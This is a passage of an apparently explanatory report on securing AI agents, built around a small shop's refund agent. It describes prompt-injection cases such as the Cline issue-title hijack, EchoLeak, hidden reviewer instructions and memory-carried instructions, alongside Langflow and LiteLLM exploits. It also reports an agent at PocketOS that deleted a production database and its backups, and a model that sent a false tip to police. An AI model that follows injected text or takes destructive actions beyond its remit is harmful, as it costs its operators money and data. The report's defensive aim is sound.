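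Reports about CVE-2026-5027 also conflict. The Stack called it the third Langflow flaw exploited in 2026, but it was the fifth on VulnCheck's list. The Stack also says that the maintainers took six months from a report in January to acknowledge and fix it, but Techzine was recommending version 1.9.0, which contains the fix, before CISA's 8 April deadline for CVE-2026-33017.

The four newest flaws, listed in IBM's October bulletin, affect every Langflow version from 1.0.0 through 1.12.8, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). Langflow released 1.12.8 and the fixed version, 1.13.0, on the same day, so an administrator who cautiously chose the smaller update remained vulnerable. Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing attacks, lists a narrower range of 1.5.0 through 1.11.4, but IBM's range is safer to follow.

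Two of the four flaws are critical and can be exploited without an account. Metasploit already includes a module for one of them, CVE-2026-93680. The module connects to a server without credentials and lists the tools the server offers through MCP, but it runs no code. As of 3 November, Cornelißen's *Langflow* (2026) had found no reports of real attacks on the new flaws.

Using the third flaw, CVE-2026-110193, a user with a basic account could get Langflow's built-in assistant to generate or submit code that runs commands on the server. This looks like an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability, which would be more familiar to readers of prompt-injection research than the first two flaws. Nobody has reported an attack that used it.

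Version 1.13.0 also turned automatic login off by default, 18 months after the first known attacks. The Langflow developer who blamed administrators for a code-execution flaw had a weak case, because the product's default let strangers in as administrators. A comment in the code did warn that the setting was only for development.

Updating to version 1.13.0 is no longer enough. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) describes a flaw, published on 3 December, that affects versions through 1.13.0 and could let a logged-in attacker read or change data they should not be able to access. It recommends version 1.13.1 or later.

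### The LiteLLM compromise

Attackers can also reach an agent through software that its developer installs. Some agent frameworks use LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program call models from many companies in the same way. On 24 March 2026, attackers published altered versions of LiteLLM (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages.

The altered code searched for passwords, cloud credentials, remote-login keys and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. In version 1.82.7, this code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malicious code ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

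Both versions were available for only a few hours. People who installed or updated LiteLLM in that time were exposed, including some who got it only because another package they installed depends on it. Developers who had fixed their installation to an earlier version were not exposed. A developer at the kettle shop who ran a routine update during those hours could have had the payment key stolen before the agent read any email.

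The attackers used stolen credentials to publish under LiteLLM's name and did not need to deceive a model. The maintainers traced the theft to a compromised security scanner in their build system. Careful review of the shop's own code, or of LiteLLM's public source code, would not have revealed the problem, because the attackers altered the published packages.

### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

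People have planted instructions for other people's AI systems. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 academic papers for AI reviewers to praise the work. In March 2026, Unit 42 described web pages with hidden instructions, including one apparently meant to get a fraudulent advertisement past an AI reviewer. Google searched a public archive of web pages for such instructions and reported in April that much of what it found was pranks, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI programs away. Some of the text was malicious, but most of the malicious text was crude.

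Finding malicious instructions on a web page proves that someone attempted an attack, but not that any agent followed them. An attacker might instruct every visiting agent to send its owner's passwords to a stranger, but the attack fails if no visiting agent has both the passwords and a way to send them.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security demonstrated the best-known email attack, in which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. The attack on the memory of ChatGPT's macOS app was also a researcher's demonstration. These cases show what was possible in real products, which a benchmark can't, but they aren't evidence of losses.

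Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports filed on GitHub for Cline, a coding assistant. The researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could take over this agent by putting hostile text in a report's title, and could then reach the credentials for publishing Cline. In February 2026, someone published an altered version of Cline using a stolen credential, apparently obtained this way. This version installed OpenClaw on users' computers without their permission, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline's developers withdrew it.

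Of these cases, only Cline's led to documented harm outside a test. The harm was mild because OpenClaw, which the attacker installed, is not malicious, but the attacker could as easily have installed something malicious. The attack began by deceiving the model, but it also depended on an agent with too much access and a build system that let an attacker who had compromised the sorting of bug reports go on to publish software.

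### What incident records miss

Known losses around agent frameworks come mainly from ordinary software flaws and stolen credentials, not from prompt injection. Attackers have good reason to prefer the first two methods. One request to a vulnerable Langflow server could give them everything on it, and the same request would work on other servers with the flaw. A prompt injection works only some of the time, and when it works, it lets the attacker do only what that agent can do.

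That may change as server flaws become scarcer and more agents can spend money. The rarity of documented injections doesn't show that models resist them, because no model in the Gray Swan competition withstood every attack. It is also hard to tell how rare harmful injections are, because the methods that reveal attacks on servers mostly don't detect injections.

Anyone can scan the internet for Langflow servers and check their versions, so VulnCheck can put out a decoy and wait for automated scanners to find it. A decoy for email injection would need an inbox that attackers want to write to, an agent with something worth stealing, and a convincing business around it. An attacker who writes one careful email to one company would probably never come across the decoy.

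Security companies also choose what to publish. VulnCheck and Sysdig sell products that help customers find or stop attacks, so they gain from reporting that attacks are increasing. The Langflow reports are credible because they include technical details, but there is little reason to expect these companies to cover every framework equally. The companies that run agents have the opposite incentive. If an agent leaks a few customers' addresses and nobody outside notices, its owner may fix the problem quietly. Outsiders can't check whether this has happened without access to private conversations.

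Many victims may not know either. After an attack on Langflow, investigators can look for strange programs, new files and connections to unfamiliar addresses, although this evidence can disappear too, as when the attacker switched off the audit log. A hijacked refund leaves no strange program behind, and the shop's payment record would show that the usual agent refunded 35 dollars with the usual credentials.

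To recognise the injection, the shop would need the original email, every message sent to the model, the tool calls it returned, and a record linking them to the payment. If the shop deletes conversations after a week to protect customers' privacy, and the accountant notices the missing money at the end of the month, the shop will probably record the loss as an agent error or ordinary refund fraud.

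## Why the research is still at an early stage

Incident records contain little information about prompt injection, so most of what is known about it comes from research papers, which are very new. David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) screened 743 records on the security of LLM agents for *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* and kept 85 papers. Two date from 2023, 21 from 2024 and 62 from 2025.

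### What researchers have studied

Hossain and colleagues classified 47 of the papers as attack research and 12 as defence research. The other 26 were mostly surveys and taxonomies. About 66 percent of the papers dealt with inputs to the model, such as prompt injection. Only four papers (4.7 percent) dealt with actions, such as misusing a tool or running harmful code. By this count, the shop's developer could find plenty of research on prompt injection through emails, but very little on what happens when the agent then calls the refund tool.

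The review also scores the papers from 0 to 5 on four qualities. They did best on stating clearly what the attacker can do (4.1 on average) and worst on real-world applicability (2.9). Experimental rigour averaged 3.8 and reproducibility 3.5, though papers on actions averaged only 3.1 for reproducibility.

Hossain and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to convenience. Anyone with access to a model can attack its input, while testing a defence requires a working agent with tools. They also think researchers gain more from a new attack than from a small improvement to a defence. Both explanations are plausible, but the review doesn't test either.

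The review's numbers should be read with some caution. It appeared as a preprint in August 2026 but covers papers only up to December 2025, so it leaves out the Gray Swan competition, *BrowseSafe++* and the other 2026 experiments. One reviewer coded most of the papers. A second coded 15 of them, and the two reportedly agreed 98 percent of the time on whether a paper was about attacks, defences or something else. That figure is impossible if each reviewer made one decision per paper, because a single disagreement among 15 papers would lower agreement to 93 percent.

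The quality grades are also inconsistent. Hossain and colleagues rated 29.9 percent of the papers excellent, 40.2 percent good, 21.8 percent fair and 8 percent preliminary. Those percentages correspond to 26, 35, 19 and 7 papers, which total 87 rather than 85.

These slips are small, but others affect the main findings. Elsewhere, the review counts 17 defence studies instead of 12, which would lower the ratio to 2.8. One of its tables cites nine different papers on attacks involving actions, but the headline figure includes only four. The reference list also omits LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, two tools for finding code flaws in agents, although the papers on both came out in the period the review covers. The 4.7 percent figure is therefore probably too low.

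Chu (2026) found a similar ratio of attack papers to defence papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Of the 116 papers Chu included, published up to April 2026, 64 were on attacks and 18 on defences, or about 3.6 to one. This is weak confirmation, because the two samples probably overlap and Chu coded every paper alone. Still, a ratio of three or four to one seems about right.

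The two reviews differ on how much of the research concerns agents' actions. Chu assigned each paper to one or more parts of an agent, and 27 of the 144 assignments (19 percent) were to the part that runs tools. Much of the difference probably comes from how the reviews classify indirect prompt injection. Hossain and colleagues classify an attack by where it starts, so they would count a study of emails that trigger refunds mainly as research on inputs. Chu would count it under tools, because the hostile text arrives in a tool's output.

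*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) identifies how the attack reached the agent in 74 papers. In 42 of them (56.8 percent), the attack came through the user's message or the system prompt, and in 24 it came through a tool's response. Researchers have therefore studied hostile tool output more than the 4.7 percent figure suggests.

The shortage of research on code execution seems more likely to be real. Only three of the 85 papers that Hossain and colleagues examined focus on agents that run code, even though code injection was the most common flaw among the real vulnerabilities that Shen and colleagues collected.

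Reviewers also disagree about how much research covers systems with several agents. Hossain and colleagues found that 39 of their 85 papers focused on such systems, more than on any other design. Shahriar and colleagues say the field mostly studies single agents, and they found only five papers that attacked the messages between agents. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) calls research on multi-agent risks largely exploratory. The same review calls defences such as prompt safety well established, but this must mean well studied rather than effective, since Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested.

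The number of papers is a poor measure of progress. Developers learned more about 12 defences from the attack study by Nasr and colleagues than from many of the papers that introduced those defences. One good defence can also make dozens of attack papers irrelevant.

Literature reviews also miss much of what people know about framework code. Chu acknowledges that the search excluded company advisories and talks at conferences such as Black Hat, with a few exceptions. Much of the evidence about LangChain and LangGraph appeared in those places, so a developer who read all 116 papers could still miss the flaw that matters most for the shop's server.

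### Why results go out of date

Frameworks change faster than researchers can publish. Langflow went from version 1.9.0 in early April 2026 to 1.13.0 by the end of October. Microsoft changed how its framework handles unfamiliar objects in checkpoints between March and April, so test results from March could have been out of date a month later.

Hossain and colleagues released their review eight months after their search period ended. In that time, Microsoft Agent Framework reached version 1.0, LangGraph released its fix for unsafe loading, and CrewAI removed its tool for running code. None of the 85 papers in the review could have tested those releases.

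Many researchers post preprints instead of waiting for peer review, so developers get results sooner, but often before independent reviewers have checked them. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a review of agents that search the web and write reports, found 34 main studies and included preprints because so many results in the area appear that way.

Some results from old versions remain useful after a new release. For example, LangChain's missing escape remained in its releases for two and a half years. Testing whether a known code flaw still exists in a new version usually takes little work, and maintainers can add the test to the ones they run before each release.

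Results that depend on a model are harder to keep current. Some of the models that Nguyen and Husain tested, such as GPT-4o, run on their makers' servers. Once a company retires such a model, outsiders can no longer repeat the experiment exactly. They can test a newer model, but the result may be very different, as Dziemian and colleagues found with two generations of Gemini. Open-weight models are easier to study over time because researchers can keep a copy.

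### Why results are hard to combine

Shahriar and colleagues counted 124 benchmarks and datasets in research on attacks, of which 93 appeared in only one paper. Most studies report an attack success rate, but the definition of success varies. In WASP, a benchmark for web agents, attackers diverted the agent from its task in up to 85.7 percent of cases but achieved their full goal in only 16.7 percent. For an agent that handles a shop's refunds, the first figure would include cases where it started looking into a bogus refund, and the second only cases where it paid the refund.

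Two studies both reported an average success rate of 84.30 percent, but the figures mean different things because the studies measured different events in different settings. Of the 66 papers that reported a success rate or a similar measure, only 19 also reported how much useful work the agent did under the same attack. Without a measure of useful work, a developer can't tell a secure agent from one that has stopped working.

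Tests with simulated tools can also miss problems. The RAS-Eval benchmark exposed 32 kinds of failure with real tools but only 16 in simulation.

Researchers also assume different attackers. Shahriar and colleagues found 77 papers that stated how much access the attacker had to the model. In 52 percent, the attacker could only send queries and see the replies. In 27 percent, the attacker needed no access to the model, and in 21 percent, the attacker knew some or all of its internal details. A success rate from the last group of papers is weak evidence of how often a stranger who can only email the shop would succeed. The high score for clarity in Hossain and colleagues' review is consistent with these differences, because papers can describe their attackers clearly and still assume different ones.

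Replication could settle some of these doubts, but it takes a lot of work. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier project in which researchers spent more than eight person-years checking whether they could reproduce nearly 750 papers on AI and security, published from 2013 to 2022. That averages about two and a half working days per paper. Replicating research on today's agents also means rebuilding the agents and paying for thousands of model calls.

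Peer review doesn't catch every problem either. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined 72 peer-reviewed security papers involving language models from 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine common problems, in areas ranging from data collection to evaluation. The papers discussed only 15.7 percent of the problems found. A result can still be correct despite such a problem, but readers can't allow for problems they don't know about.

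A developer can be much more confident that a particular version of a framework contains a flaw than that one framework is 20 percentage points safer than another. Several researchers found the LangGraph flaws independently, and Garby and colleagues discovered leaks in CaMeL by running and examining its code. But nobody has repeated Nguyen and Husain's comparison of AutoGen and CrewAI with matched prompts.

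### The comparison with SQL injection

Web security went through a similar early stage. According to David C, people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. A decade of breaches led to better methods and safer defaults, and he says the flaw is now rare on websites.

In December 2025, David C argued that agents may well face some bad years of prompt injection, and that a reliable fix may not follow as it did for SQL injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had once suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). But models have no equivalent of the parameterized query, so David C expects prompt injection to remain a risk that developers can only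 reduce. He suggests that an application that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

Many flaws in framework code resemble SQL injection. LangGraph's filter flaw was SQL injection, and LangChain's missing escape was the same mistake in another format. Both formats have fixed rules, so developers could correct the code and fix the flaw regardless of what an attacker wrote. Restricting a checkpoint to known types is a similar fix.

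An email written in ordinary English can cause a model to call a refund tool, so there is no special character to escape. David C describes detectors, special training and marking outside text as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the model doesn't make.

Some SQL flaws can't be fixed with parameterized queries, the usual remedy. A parameterized query protects a website because the programmer writes the query and the visitor supplies only a value. In LlamaIndex's tool for answering questions from a database, the model writes the query, so there is no fixed structure to protect, and the developers had the database block dangerous operations instead. The problem was even harder in PALChain, because the model's output was supposed to be a program.

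The comparison with web security explains little about how attackers got into Langflow without logging in, because a missing login check isn't a confusion between data and instructions. But Langflow was slow to turn off automatic administrator login, just as web security was slow to adopt safer defaults.

### Is this mostly an old problem?

Arguably, the field needs better practice more than better research. Attackers broke into Langflow through familiar flaws, and Shifat and colleagues found no new class of weakness in published advisories. Shahriar and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 34 flaws in 20 open-source agents, including code injection, SQL injection and command injection, and that 23 of the flaws received CVE numbers. Developers already know how to prevent most such flaws.

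Even prompt injection resembles an older problem, the confused deputy, and the usual advice to limit a program's privileges still applies. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can ask the shop for a refund but can't issue one, so an agent that has read a stranger's email should also only be able to ask, a limit the shop's developer could enforce today.

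The history of SQL injection also supports this view. Attacks peaked at least ten years after people had publicly described the problem, so by then the main obstacle was getting developers to act on what was known.

This argument is convincing for most known attacks on agent servers, but less so for agents that need to do more than the strictest rule allows. If the shop wants to pay small refunds automatically, it needs to know how often its remaining safeguards will fail. If it sends them to staff, it needs to know how often a hostile email will fool the staff, which Kolluri and colleagues' experiment did not settle.

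Researchers have barely tested attacks that work through an agent's long-term memory. Chu describes a hypothetical support agent that reads a hidden instruction in a customer's receipt and saves it to memory. Six weeks later, the agent follows the instruction and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund, yet the logs of both conversations look normal.

Chu found no benchmark that covers attacks carried from one session to another. Shahriar and colleagues found that only one of 25 papers that measured weaknesses in agents tested persistent memory. The shop's developer can learn from old security principles not to trust a note from a stranger, but not how often the agent will act on one. The shop therefore has to stop the agent from saving anything strangers write or accept a risk of unknown size.

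## Which protective measures have evidence behind them

The shop's developer has to decide how to run the agent before researchers settle these questions. Government agencies and professional bodies have published plenty of advice, most of it in 2026. Little of it is binding, and it is rarely backed by tests on agents. But many of the recommended measures are older than language models, and their record in other software is some evidence of how well they work.

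### What official bodies recommend

The broadest advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance contains recommendations but no measurements of how well they work. The agencies say that large gaps in current methods of testing agents make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

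The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out the shop's agent, which reads customers' addresses and pays out money. But the agencies also recommend human approval before high-impact actions, which would be pointless if agents did only low-risk work. They seem to expect many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they advise.

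The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, is a list of risks compiled by experts, with entries tied to real events (OWASP, 2025). The example for the first entry, in which an attacker changes an agent's goal, is EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. EchoLeak was a demonstration with no known victims, so it shows that the risk is real but not how common it is. The list also introduces the principle of "least agency", which the security company Aikido summarises as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks.

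NIST, the US standards institute, is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI. Its page on the project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the versions for agents as proposals on 20 October 2026. The only draft it offered was for predictive AI. (A September executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so anyone searching for this work needs both terms.)

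NIST has made more progress on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. In October, NIST followed with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, minimal and temporary access, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten.

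NIST also asked companies and researchers for their views. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents. The most common request was to extend existing frameworks instead of creating new ones, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which might have to follow any new rules, both made this request. These responses are expert opinion, which is weaker evidence than test results.

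On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies define an incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, this definition treats an attacker's prompt injection as an instruction. So if a hostile email caused a shop's agent to issue a refund, that wouldn't count as an incident, though several of the practices would still help the shop.

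US federal agencies that use agent frameworks must meet the deadlines in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, but the kettle shop does not have to.

### Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs. The database or payment provider checks the agent's credential on each request and refuses anything the credential doesn't allow, regardless of what the model has read.

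Limiting an agent's permissions also helps when nobody is attacking. In May 2026, an AI agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database along with its backups. PocketOS's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. If that account is right, a credential that couldn't delete backups would have saved them.

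A thief can do less with a stolen credential if it has narrow permissions and expires quickly. Many agents use API keys, strings of characters that work for anyone who has them. *Back to the Future*, an August NIST post by two staff members, warns that these keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, and recommends credentials that last only as long as a short-lived agent does. Some newer credentials also require the caller to prove that it holds a separate secret key, so a copied credential is useless on its own.

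An attacker who controls the server can still use a credential before it expires. On one of VulnCheck's Langflow decoys, the attacker's program took about 20 seconds to search for credentials, so even a 15-minute lifetime would leave time for automated theft.

The service also has to check permissions on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent that relies on permissions checked at startup. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent, and the agent keeps using the old permissions. The attacker can then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

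Databases and operating systems have relied on permission checks for decades. Lazer and colleagues provide some evidence that these checks also work for agents. Their authorization checks stopped their attacks between agents in all four frameworks they tested. But permissions can't stop an agent from misusing the access it needs. For example, the shop's agent must be able to issue a 35-dollar refund, so it can also send one to the wrong customer.

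### Sandboxes and outgoing traffic

A sandbox protects the rest of the machine from code that the model writes. The operating system or a virtual machine blocks that code from opening files or using functions outside a permitted set. For example, the code can't read a shop's payment key if the key is stored outside the permitted files.

The flaw in CrewAI's Python sandbox showed that the strength of the sandbox matters. A container or virtual machine enforces its limits from outside the language the code is written in. Containers and virtual machines can have flaws too, and under the October practices, operators should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The practices also recommend using infrastructure once and then discarding it, which removes anything an attacker has installed there.

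Sandboxes have a long record of containing hostile code, but they do little to prevent harmful actions that the agent is allowed to take. That probably explains why NemoClaw, despite its sandbox, was no safer than OpenClaw in Wei and colleagues' test. At the shop, for example, the payment provider issues the refund, outside any sandbox.

Limits on outgoing traffic make it harder to send stolen data away. A firewall or gateway outside the agent allows connections only to addresses on a list. The shop's agent might need to reach only the model provider, the database, the payment provider and the email service. The altered LiteLLM packages could still have found the shop's payment key, but they couldn't have sent it to an unlisted address. The same limit would have blocked the LangChain attack that sent a secret to an address the attacker chose.

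The joint guidance mentions outgoing traffic only as an example of something that may need human approval. A fixed list of allowed destinations is better for routine connections because nobody has to judge each one. The October practices recommend a strict list, with traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that, after an incident, operators should check that the list works before restarting an agent.

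Firewalls are old and well understood, but they fail when an attacker can use a permitted destination. The shop's agent must email customers, so a hostile customer could get it to include another customer's address in a reply. The firewall would let the reply through as an ordinary connection to the email service. The shop would need a separate rule on what an email may contain, or a data-flow policy like those CaMeL and FIDES enforce.

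### Proving who is at each end

A login stops strangers from sending commands to an agent server, and a certificate lets the agent check that a service it contacts, such as a payment provider, is genuine. The Australian agency and its partners recommend that both sides prove their identity whenever agents call each other or outside services. They also recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions, because attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name that resembles a real one.

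The Langflow attacks are strong evidence for logins, because a working login would have kept many of the attackers out.

Authentication wouldn't have kept out every attacker, since a hostile customer may have a valid account. The server also has to check what each user owns, which Langflow failed to do for flows. Similarly, a certificate shows which server sent a tool description but not whether the description is safe, and hostile descriptions easily fooled some of the models that Sakib and colleagues tested.

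### Fast fixes and fixed versions

Installing a fix removes a known flaw, but there may be little time to do it. Attackers tried to exploit the Langflow flaw, for example, within 20 hours of the advisory. An organization that updates once a week has only about a 12 percent chance of updating within 20 hours of an advisory published at a random time, since a week has 168 hours.

Updating quickly also carries a risk, since a routine update at the wrong time could install the altered LiteLLM. Developers avoided it if they had set their installer to use one exact earlier version, which is called pinning. But a pinned version with a known flaw stays vulnerable until someone changes it.

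A reasonable compromise is to pin every dependency, let routine updates wait a few days, and install a security fix as soon as the maintainers publish an advisory with the fixed version. Waiting helps only if someone else discovers a malicious release in that time. If a team can't install a security fix within hours, it can take the server off the public internet until it has. Neither delaying routine updates nor installing security fixes quickly protects against a flaw that only attackers know about. Developers also have to switch on some fixes themselves, such as LangGraph's strict mode.

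### Records that the agent can't change

Logging can reveal an attack and show how it happened, but it doesn't stop one. The shop's log should link each refund to the email and model calls behind it, and show that the agent issued the refund. If the agent uses an employee's account, the log shows only the employee's name, which is one reason NIST wants each agent to have its own identity.

An attacker who controls the server may erase the evidence, as one of VulnCheck's attackers tried to do by switching off an audit log. The joint guidance therefore advises running agents where they can't write to logs, and having a person review any request to delete one. A TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, recommends relying on logs from the systems the agent acts on. At the shop, that would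 mean comparing the agent's record with the payment provider's.

A company might need to keep its logs for more than two months. According to the same piece, Anthropic said that a false tip one of its models sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days.

Logs can also be too large for anyone to read. One way to find the relevant part is to plant a canary, an item that no legitimate task should touch. The shop could add a fake customer to its database and raise an alarm whenever the agent reads that record. This might catch an agent that somebody has told to copy the whole customer list, but it would miss a single fraudulent refund. Companies have long used logs to investigate break-ins, but the joint guidance cites no test of how often logs reveal a hijacked agent whose actions all look normal.

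### Does human approval work?

Code can make a tool wait for a person's approval, but the protection then depends on whether that person notices anything wrong. The joint guidance recommends requiring approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, and having designers or operators choose those actions. Leaving the choice to them is sensible, because an attacker might manipulate a model into skipping approval.

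NIST's staff warn against relying too heavily on human approval. They expect people who get too many requests from agents to start clicking "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. They compare this to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker sends login requests to someone's phone until that person accepts one.

The comparison between login requests and an agent's requests is plausible but imperfect. A login request that someone didn't initiate is a clear sign of an attack, but a refund request gives an employee no such sign, because nearly all refund requests are genuine. An agent's requests may therefore be harder to judge, even when there are few of them. Neither NIST's post nor the joint guidance gives a figure for how often people approve such requests without reading them.

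The relevant measure is the share of hostile requests that staff approve. Their overall approval rate can be high whether or not they read the requests. If two of 1,000 refund requests are hostile, an employee who reads everything and catches both will approve 99.8 percent, and one who reads nothing will approve 100 percent.

The shop could measure this by mixing invented hostile requests with the real ones and having the program discard the invented ones even if staff approve them. If staff approved 10 of 50, the true rate would probably be between 11 and 33 percent. Recording how long each decision took would also help. An employee who approves a request in under a second can't have read it, while one who takes a minute may have read it and been fooled. Sending staff fewer requests might help if they are approving them unread, but not if they are being fooled.

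Kolluri and colleagues showed that a better planner can reduce the number of approval requests, but they didn't test whether people review requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. NIST's staff mention another option, approving a plan for several actions at once. One careless click then allows more actions, as with Microsoft's CodeAct.

The content of the approval screen probably matters as well. The login company Auth0 lists "human-agent trust exploitation" among OWASP's ten risks, in which attackers use an agent's persuasiveness to get people to do something unsafe. If the model writes the explanation on the screen, a hostile email can influence that explanation. The program could instead show the order, the price and the payment card directly from the database. An employee looking at the forged notice from management would then see that no order exists. The shop could test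 both versions of the screen with the same invented requests.

### Grading the measures

The table uses three grades. "Long tested" means code enforces the measure and it has a long record in other software. "Tested on agents" means experiments support it. "Recommended" means official bodies advise it, but the documents described above don't measure its effect on agents. Patching only partly fits the "Long tested" grade, because code doesn't make anyone install an update.

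| Measure | Grade | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Long tested, with some tests on agents | Misuse of access the agent needs |
| Short-lived credentials | Long tested | Theft and use before expiry |
| Sandbox for model-written code | Long tested | Actions through permitted tools |
| List of permitted network addresses | Long tested | Data sent through a permitted service |
| Logins and server certificates | Long tested | Hostile account holders and hostile text from genuine servers |
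| Fast patching and pinned versions | Long tested, but people must do it | Flaws without a known fix |
| Data-flow policies | Tested on agents | False content and blocked honest tasks |
| Model training and detectors | Tested on agents, with poor results against adaptive attacks | Attackers who keep rewriting their text |
| Logs the agent can't change | Recommended | Harm done before anyone looks |
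| Human approval | Recommended | People who don't read, or who believe the attacker |

A higher grade means stronger evidence that a measure works as intended, not that it matters more to a particular organization. A sandbox is of little use to an agent that never runs code. Human approval may be the only safeguard left when a refund depends on whether a customer's story is true.

### When several layers fail together

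The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends several overlapping layers of protection. On the shop's server, a login and a recent update could keep most attackers out. If one got in through an unknown flaw, the sandbox would restrict which files they could reach, the network list would block the attacker's own address, and any leaked credential would soon expire. Logs on another machine would help the shop work out what happened.

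Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives a reliable estimate of the combined risk only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the shop protects refunds with a detector, a model trained to resist injection, and an employee who approves each payment. It tests each layer separately on the same 1,000 hostile emails, and each fails on 100 of them, or 10 percent. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, which means one email in 1,000 would get past all three layers.

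That answer is right only if the layers fail independently of each other. But a convincing notice from management could get past all three for the same reason. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 emails are that convincing, and each layer also misses 50 of the other 950, independently of the other layers. Each layer's failure rate is still 10 percent. On average, only about 0.14 of the 950 emails would get past all three layers (950 × (50/950)³), but all 50 convincing ones would. The shop would therefore pay about 50 bad refunds, rather than the one calculated by multiplying the failure rates.

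Even 5 percent may be too optimistic, because an attacker who works out what the 50 emails have in common can choose to send only emails like those, and the three layers together will then stop very few of them.

This kind of overlap appeared in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, where attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models far more often than the average attempt did. Much of that difference probably comes from the quality of the attacks, which the multiplication doesn't account for. The joint guidance suggests having a second agent check a task before the first carries it out, and requiring several agents to agree on some actions. Those checks will add less protection than they appear to if all the agents read the same hostile email.

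A refund check that uses only the order record adds more protection, because an attacker can't get past it by writing a better email. But the check shares a server with other protections, so a single flaw that lets an attacker run code there may also let them change the check, skip the approval step and delete the log. The shop should therefore have at least one limit on a system that the attacker would have to break into separately. If the payment provider offers a daily cap on refunds, the shop can set one there and give the agent a credential that can't raise it.
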